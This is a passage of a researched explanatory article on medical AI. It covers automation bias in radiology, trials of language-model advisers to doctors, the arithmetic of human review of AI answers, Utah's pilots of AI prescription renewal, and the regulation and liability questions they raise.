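Even the most experienced group gave the right category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists typically rated the system's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two, which may explain why they deferred to it so often.

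These figures do not measure how often software misleads radiologists in practice. Three in ten suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez says is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. The researchers simulated the tool and chose its errors, and a real product's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. The radiologists also knew that no patient would suffer if they were careless.

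The high error rate could distort the results in either direction. It gave the radiologists many chances to go wrong, but also reason to become suspicious. A radiologist who had seen a real tool be right many times might be more likely than those in the study to accept its next mistake.

The experiment also had no readings without AI, so nobody knows how the same radiologists would have done alone on the 12 mammograms. The gap between 80 and 20 per cent therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones.

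Two later experiments did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the software marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 23 per cent of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63 per cent without AI, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

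The other experiment used a real commercial product for mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers each examined 60 cases, first alone and six weeks later with the software. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely. But on 14 normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, they raised fewer false alarms than they had alone. The researchers chose many cases that the software had got wrong, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary screening, but the readers seem to have been better at dismissing a false mark than at finding a cancer that the software had not marked.

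### How the trial and the experiment can both be right

MASAI measured the effect of a fairly accurate tool across every woman screened, while Dratsch and colleagues measured radiologists' accuracy when the tool was wrong. Software can do serious harm when it is wrong and still improve screening as a whole if its errors are rare enough.

The results for inexperienced radiologists in the experiment show how much the AI's error rate matters. With 30 per cent of suggestions wrong, these radiologists would be correct about 62 per cent of the time overall (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8). If only 2 per cent were wrong and the radiologists were just as easily misled, they would be correct about 78 per cent of the time. Each wrong suggestion would be just as harmful, but few women would be affected.

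The conditions in MASAI also made it easier for radiologists to resist a false alarm. They were more experienced than most of those in the experiment, they read the images before seeing the marks, and two of them read every examination with the top score. They were told to recall nearly all the women in the extra-high-risk group but recalled only 38.9 per cent.

Low scores on images that contain cancer are a greater concern. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norway, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of cancers found at screening but only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, the other 55 per cent of interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist, who could see that the software had not given them the top score. Many interval cancers are invisible at screening,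 so a second reader would not have caught them all. But some of MASAI's 82 interval cancers may have been visible and missed because a low score led the radiologist to look less closely. The trial's totals cannot show how many, because they combine any such misses with the cancers that the software helped radiologists to find.

Sánchez hypothesizes that tools of this kind help because a clinician can easily check a marked area by looking at it, whereas checking a chatbot's written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He also warns against treating the weaker evidence of harm as evidence of safety, since researchers usually design trials to detect benefits.

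### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every woman's images, and Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". Researchers in Spain have since tested a workflow in which AI alone reads most women's images.

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues studied 31,301 women who had mammograms between 2022 and 2024, and published their results in March 2026. They used the same version of Transpara as MASAI, but they counted examinations it classed as low risk as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest, about a third of the total. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this reduced the radiologists' work by 63.6 per cent compared with standard double reading. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women,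 and the recall rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent. The programme would recall about seven more women for each additional cancer found, compared with about one in MASAI.

The higher detection rate is little evidence of whether the software cleared the right women, because this workflow finds cancers only in the examinations that radiologists still read. A full count of the women with cancer whom the software wrongly cleared has to include those diagnosed with interval cancers in the following years.

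On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced European certification for commercially available software that can report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist, the first breast AI with such approval. At least one radiologist must still read all remaining examinations. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that Vara's main supporting evidence is PRAIM, which tested software that assisted radiologists, who chose when to use it. Each country's guidelines will determine whether its screening programme can let the software report mammograms alone.

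As a safeguard, Vara uses a second system to monitor its screening software. It tracks changes in the mammography machines and in daily performance, and returns a site to full radiologist reading if these move outside set limits. This should catch a faulty machine or a sudden shift in scores fairly quickly. But if the software clears a woman who has cancer, the mistake may go unnoticed until she develops symptoms or comes to her next screening, which in Sweden is up to two years later.

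## General language models as advisers to doctors

The software in MASAI only scores mammograms, but a doctor can ask a large language model about almost any patient and get possible diagnoses, tests to order and a treatment plan. If the model only advises, it is at level A1 of Liu and Liu's scale, the same level as a sepsis alert, however general it is.

The usual argument for using language models as advisers is that the doctor will catch the model's mistakes. To test that, researchers have to compare doctors who use the model with the model working alone. Most trials instead compare doctors who use the model with doctors who don't have it, which shows only whether the model helps doctors.

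In the best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 76 per cent, and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74 per cent. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

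These physicians could consult GPT-4 as much or as little as they liked, so having access to it did not necessarily mean using it well. Written cases also suit a language model because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and selected the facts worth recording.

### Advice during a simulated consultation

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested giving doctors advice while they are still questioning the patient. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. In 140 of these, chosen at random, a separate program processed the conversation and displayed likely diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do. The program had no access to the case notes, so it could use only the information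 the doctor had obtained from the patient.

The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, these included the right one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the program and 62.3 per cent without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from 3 to 23 percentage points. When only the doctor's first choice was counted, the gain was 9 points and could be due to chance.

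The study's design favoured the program. Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from looking anything up, so part of the gain may come from having any reference source. At least one of them is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the program.

The program's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, and in 29 of those (57 per cent) the doctor's first diagnosis matched it. In the other 120 consultations, the program ran in the background, where the doctors couldn't see it. Its suggestion was wrong in 47 of these, and the doctors made the same mistake unprompted in 19 (40 per cent). Automation bias could therefore explain only the gap between 40 and 57 per cent, and the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

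The hidden runs also suggest a limit on human review. A case that misleads the software often misleads the doctor too, and she is unlikely to catch a mistake she would have made herself.

Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between the assisted doctors and the program alone, but the study had so few consultations that the doctors could have been much better or much worse than the program. The advice seemed to help mostly in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, while in the easiest quarter it fell by 8. Some of this pattern arises because the researchers graded difficulty by how well the unassisted doctors had done. Cases on which those doctors happened to do badly would show a gain even if the advice were useless.

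### How the model presents its answer

The form of the advice may matter as well. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

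| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the unaided group | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists judge when the model is wrong. The last column supports this only in part, since radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis resisted wrong answers just as well. The list of five stands out as harmful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses not on it.

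GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. It got one more case right than when it gave only a diagnosis, a difference of five percentage points because every radiologist saw the same 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. Each format contained only four to seven wrong diagnoses, which is little evidence about what kinds of error radiologists catch. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

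### Language models in working clinics

Trials with real patients have mostly measured things other than accuracy. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two busy hospitals in western China. A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients on their phones for about three and a half minutes. It then wrote a report, with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, for the specialist to read before the appointment.

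Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with PreA and 4.4 minutes without it, a reduction of 29 per cent, or about 24 per cent counting the time specialists spent reading the reports. Patients who had used PreA rated communication with the doctor as easier (4.0 out of 5, against 3.4), although they knew which group they were in.

Tao and colleagues detected no difference in the specialists' decisions, judging by the specialists' clinical notes. They take this as evidence that the specialists did not simply copy the chatbot. The result is equally consistent with the chatbot saving time without changing the quality of decisions. Independent reviewers scored the diagnoses in PreA's reports at 4.5 out of 5 and those in the specialists' notes at 2.5, but many of the notes were blank, and notes written in a hurry are a poor guide to what a doctor thought. The trial did not measure whether patients recovered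 better.

The best evidence on patients' health comes from Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe on their own, see most of its patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, as a safety net. The tool sends the officer's notes to a language model at key moments, such as when the officer enters a diagnosis, and returns a green, yellow or red signal with comments. Devex reports that in a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits, AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 16 per cent and treatment errors by 13 per cent.

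A randomised trial then tested whether AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, helped patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

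Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Adjustment could reverse the direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with AI Consult and 24 without. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

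Expert reviewers of the officers' records were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in visits with AI Consult. But officers could copy the model's text into the record, so better notes do not necessarily mean that they reasoned better or treated the patient differently.

The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the reviewers thought their response justified in only 284. At most 82 of the 716 unjustified responses involved doubtful advice, so in most of them the officers failed to make full use of good advice.

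More worryingly, officers in an earlier study of the same clinics seemed to follow potentially harmful advice more often than beneficial advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to press a button to consult the model. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits. Officers adopted it at least partly in 67 of these (58 per cent), but followed only 22 per cent of beneficial advice.

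Inertia could explain much of the gap, so bad advice may not have been more persuasive than good advice. Officers changed nothing in 62 per cent of all visits. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that in most of them the model had failed to object to a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer who changes nothing after such advice counts as having followed it, but one who changes nothing after good advice counts as having ignored it.

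### When the combination beats both

Single trials differ too much in their tasks and models to settle whether adding a person improves on AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

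On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on this scale. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 on tasks where the AI was better. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

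Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time at both. People alone identified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, and with the AI they reached 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone managed 55 per cent, little better than tossing a coin. With the AI they reached 69 per cent, still four points below the AI alone.

Most of these experiments predate chatbots. On 26 October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found and read the studies and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI working alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone,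 by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The results also vary so widely between studies that the average does not predict the result at any particular hospital. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of experiments, on different kinds of AI, showed the same pattern that Goh and colleagues found among physicians.

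### The arithmetic of review

A short calculation shows why a competent reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a model answers every case and a doctor reviews each answer. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the doctor replaces with wrong ones. The doctor corrects *e*·*c* of all cases and spoils (1 − *e*)·*w* of them, so accuracy changes by

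*e*·*c* − (1 − *e*)·*w*.

Take a doctor who corrects 40 per cent of the model's errors and spoils 5 per cent of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| Model's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 40 | +4.0 points |
| 10% | 40 | 45 | −0.5 points |
| 2% | 8 | 49 | −4.1 points |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row. As the model improves, the doctor has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly change. For this doctor, the corrections and the new errors balance when the model errs in 11 per cent of cases, a share given by *w*/(*c* + *w*).

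If a model's error rate is *e*, a reviewer improves accuracy only when they are more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. That factor is 4 when the model errs in 20 per cent of cases, 9 at 10 per cent and 49 at 2 per cent, so reviewers have to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones as models improve. The trials above tested versions of GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. Doctors who could improve on GPT-4's answers may well make the newer models' answers less accurate.

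The results for bird pictures and hotel reviews fit this account. The AI's error rate was 27 per cent in both tasks, so the difference in results came entirely from the people checking its answers. Those checking bird pictures raised accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. Those checking hotel reviews introduced more errors than they corrected.

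In the radiology study, GPT-4's step-by-step answers were right in 16 of the 20 cases. The radiologists departed from its right answers 6 to 9 per cent of the time, which lowered their accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points. They rejected 70 per cent of its wrong answers, but seeing that a diagnosis is wrong is easier than finding the right one. Correcting every wrong answer they rejected would have gained them 14 points and put them well ahead of GPT-4. They finished behind it, so they can have corrected no more than about 37 per cent of its errors.

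One way to improve reviewers is to tell them how their cases turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most gave participants few chances to learn. When people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on outcomes, people and AI together tended to do better than either the people or the AI alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. The studies differed in other ways too, so an experiment that varies the feedback would be a better test.

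Another way is for the doctor to review only the cases that the model flags as doubtful. Suppose a model errs in 20 of 1,000 cases and flags 50, which contain 10 of those errors. The doctor in the table would correct four of the 10 errors and spoil two right answers, for a net gain of two. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would produce a net loss of 41. This may partly explain why, in the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those studies may have differed in other ways. The approach depends on the model identifying its doubtful answers accurately, and errors it makes with high confidence would reach the patient unreviewed.

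### What accuracy scores leave out

The formula assumes that every case has one right answer, that the model has the facts it needs to find it, and that all errors are equally bad. None of these assumptions is reliably true in a clinic.

AI Consult can use only what the clinical officer has typed. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi officer named Njeri, who put a stethoscope to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect that a specialist later confirmed. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch the defect, but the software could not have detected the sound.

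The model also lacked facts that local staff take for granted. In the 2024 visits, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although Nairobi lies about 1,800 metres above sea level, where such a reading is unremarkable. It also misread "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. Agweyu and colleagues found that inappropriate advice often involved tests that the clinics could not do or medicines they did not stock.

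Written cases don't test most of what a doctor adds to a language model's advice, because whoever wrote them has already gathered the facts. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that advanced language models score 84 to 93 per cent on medical licensing exams but 45 to 69 per cent on tasks drawn from practice. Newer models may do better on both, but better reasoning cannot provide the findings of an examination that nobody has done.

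Patients' preferences are a different kind of omission. Two people with the same cancer may reasonably choose differently, one accepting harsh treatment for a chance of living longer and the other refusing it. If a doctor sets aside the model's recommendation because the patient doesn't want it, a marking scheme with a single right answer counts the decision as an error. Most of the trials above scored diagnoses, where preferences matter little, so they are weak evidence about treatment. Doctors do not always ask what patients want either, and may not have time to in a four-minute consultation. The patients who talked to PreA before the consultation found their doctors more attentive.

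The last assumption, that errors are equally bad, matters most when the model is very accurate. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the doctor in the table corrects 8 errors and makes 49 right answers wrong. Review would still do more good than harm if the errors the doctor corrected were, on average, more than about six times as serious as those the doctor introduced. That could easily happen if doctors change minor details freely but reliably stop dangerous prescriptions.

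Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, describe a case in which five language models read the same brain scan of a patient with a stroke caused by a blocked artery. One model reported a bleed, on the wrong side of the brain. This was a grave error, since the two conditions need very different treatment. Toma and Yusupov argue that AI learns from populations and does worst on rare and unusual patients, for whom a doctor's judgement is most needed. The Madrid results suggest the opposite, since advice seemed to help most in the hardest cases, but a case can be hard for a family doctor and still be common in a model's training text.

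Hospitals have reasons besides accuracy to keep a doctor in charge, such as having someone accountable for the decision. But the studies so far do not show whether doctors catch grave errors more often than trivial ones. Spitzer and colleagues did not assess the harm that wrong diagnoses could cause. In the Penda trial, 14 patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the group without it died or were hospitalised. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance "safe" in the trial's abstract, but acknowledge that they could not rule out rare harms and that detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

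## Medical AI that decides without a doctor

A clinical officer in Nairobi can ignore AI Consult, but some medical software makes the decision itself. The FDA cleared an early example in 2018, the retinal screening system IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. Vara's mammogram software received European certification in 2026. Each does one kind of test, but companies in Utah are now trying out software that prescribes treatment.

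Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox. A company proposes a product that state law forbids or might forbid, and the state agrees not to enforce particular rules against it for a limited time while collecting data. Doctronic runs the first prescribing pilot. Its chatbot answers health questions, and the company also sells video appointments with doctors.

### How the software renews a prescription

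The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Doctronic's AI may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but may not start a new drug or change the treatment.

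To request a renewal, a patient proves their identity through an outside checking service and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. It then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the software sends the prescription to the patient's pharmacy.

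A case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the patient's answers conflict, fall outside the guidelines, or suggest that the medicine is doing harm. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a doctor. The software declines the request if it cannot identify the patient or read the label.

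Doctors check fewer decisions as the pilot goes on. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, which is human-confirmed execution (A2) on Liu and Liu's scale. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. These later phases would be bounded delegated action (A3).

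These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If a dangerous error affected one patient in 500, there would be a 61 per cent chance that it did not occur among the first 250 patients, and an 8 per cent chance that it did not occur among all 1,250. The second phase may also involve less checking than the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10 per cent of cases, which would miss most such errors.

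### Whether a renewal is routine

Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs, including asthma inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives, and pills for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

The company describes renewing these drugs as repetitive administrative work. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, disagreed in a letter of 20 April and asked for the pilot to stop. Its members argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made much the same objection. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026), state officials replied that a doctor still reviewed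 every recommendation. That reply is a good answer only for the first phase of the pilot.

The software's main handicap is that it has no access to the patient's health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not that the patient's kidneys are failing or that a hospital doctor stopped the drug last week. The software has to rely on the patient to mention such things.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making access to patients' records compulsory, according to its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). It decided against this partly because about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might have no record to retrieve. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason when a patient declines both.

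The officials gave two arguments for thinking this safe enough, the first of which is weak. They said that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most, including any that need routine laboratory monitoring. But Doctronic's list includes five drugs for which the same memorandum proposes or mentions laboratory tests. It proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before receiving apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots and can cause bleeding. It also proposes a blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure pill, and mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug.

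The second argument, that ordinary renewals are often no better informed, is stronger. In many practices a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew medicines for patients whose earlier records they cannot see, and a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The officials admit the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist at least talks to the patient face to face, and past records are most useful to a doctor in long-term illness.

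They also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding screening questions and doctors' visits for several riskier drugs. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists the removal of one drug and stricter requirements on health records among later changes to the pilot.

### Results from the first five months

The published results cover the first five months, when a doctor still authorised every request. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before accepting the rest. They agreed with 69 per cent of the referrals and thought the others were overcautious.

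For every 100 requests, doctors accepted about 66 recommended renewals and questioned 6, while the software referred 19 cases that needed a doctor and 9 that did not. Unnecessary referrals delay patients but do not expose them to a bad prescription. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. As with the threshold for a sepsis alert, this would probably let through more mistakes, and state officials say they are in no hurry to make the change.

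In 97 per cent of recommended renewals, at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate, which is a more flattering figure. But a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A second doctor might have objected to some of the renewals that the first accepted if they had reviewed those too.

According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If so, 91 per cent may be about as much agreement as any competent prescriber could expect. But the sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic and knew what the AI had recommended, so automation bias may have made them more likely to accept it. The state has begun an independent review.

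Agreement between the doctors and the AI is also a limited measure of safety, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information that the AI had collected. If the software had no question about recent hospital stays and a patient forgot to mention one, the software and the doctor could both make the same mistake.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its AI's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user trying to trick the system might exploit, though officials thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. These results reflect the combined work of the AI and the doctors reviewing it. Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven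 months, so there were no results yet from software that renewed prescriptions on its own.

Officials also said they had no robust evidence of benefit. They plan to measure outcomes such as whether patients take their medicines more regularly, but mostly in later phases. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) would require prospective studies showing that patients do at least as well as they do under ordinary care. Ardic finds that researchers have done relatively little prospective testing of clinical AI agents in routine practice.

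### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah approved more pilots without waiting for the later phases. Legion Health's software renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines, such as antidepressants. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's software issues first prescriptions for acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
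|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Prescribe and refill acne creams and gels |
| Doctor reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |

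According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's software in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with its AI but sets no minimum, and its rates of 91 and 97 per cent would both miss Legion's targets. If doctors agree with each other only about as often as they agree with Doctronic's AI, a second doctor might miss Legion's targets too, though much will depend on what counts as a disagreement.

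Legion's software must pass a patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. It may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives.

Nolla's software has a larger role, since no doctor has decided on the treatment beforehand. It examines photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to set questions. Yet doctors check fewer of its decisions in advance than in the other two pilots. Its narrow task partly compensates for this, as the patients are adults without severe acne, the software cannot prescribe pills, and it can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance. According to Nolla's own figures, clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of the software's recommendations in real cases.

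Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a modest first approval leads to much wider use without the same scrutiny. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in about nine months, and the state mentions about 40 further proposals in its slides. Doctronic hopes to add injected drugs to its list. Gradual expansion could be reasonable if each step followed good results from the last, but Utah approved Nolla's pilot before publishing any results from unsupervised renewals.

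### How American and European law mark the line

A state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves several federal questions open, including whether the software is a medical device, whether it needed the FDA's permission first, and whether only humans may prescribe. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend on the FDA not intervening, and its position could change.

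American law exempts decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if a health professional can independently review the basis of its recommendation. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Software that prescribes on its own cannot qualify, because no professional reviews anything before the patient receives the drug. Failing to qualify does not by itself answer Gerke's questions about whether the software is a device and what approval it needs.

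The test depends on whether a professional can review the recommendation, which is easier to establish than whether she does. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find a similar assumption in other fields of regulation. When an AI only presents information, the law treats the human as the decision-maker, even though people may come to approve whatever the AI suggests. Reed and colleagues think the organisation using the AI should prevent this through training and internal procedures.

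Regulators are also considering whether to treat AI more like a doctor than a device. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 on evaluating devices that use generative AI much as physicians are evaluated. Utah's slides list a licence for medical AI among several long-term options, with a supervised "digital residency" like a new doctor's years of training.

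The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems under Article 14. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk because of the regulated product it belongs to or the use its maker intends, not because of how much it does without a person. An advisory tool and a system that acts alone can therefore both be high-risk, while a highly autonomous agent may not be.

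The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Vara obtained its certification before either date. Gardhouse and colleagues expect that Article 14's approach, once it applies, will fit poorly with systems designed to work largely without people. A hospital could comply fairly easily when a doctor sees every case. When no radiologist opens a mammogram, it is harder to say what oversight means, except that someone monitors the software's overall performance and can switch it off.

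### Who is liable for a mistake

Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves injured patients free to seek any legal remedy from the company, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed or limited its liability. State officials reviewing the terms for their May memorandum found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", a denial that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and a limit on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The officials argued that a company whose AI helps to issue prescriptions is exercising the kind of judgement for which doctors can be sued. They proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The state's slides later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability".

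No court has yet ruled on such a case. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says that courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but this helps patients only if they can establish that the company owes them something. TechTarget reports that Mello finds the contract unclear on this.

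Legal responsibility usually depends on what someone could have foreseen and what precautions they took. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI makes both harder to establish because its actions can be unexpected, and because the firm that builds a model, the firm that adapts it and the organisation that uses it each know only part of the risk. A narrow task makes the problem easier. Nolla can list every treatment its software can prescribe and test when the software chooses each one, so the company would struggle to claim that a wrong choice from the list was unforeseeable. That claim would be more plausible for an agent that could order any drug.

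### Access, speed and consistency

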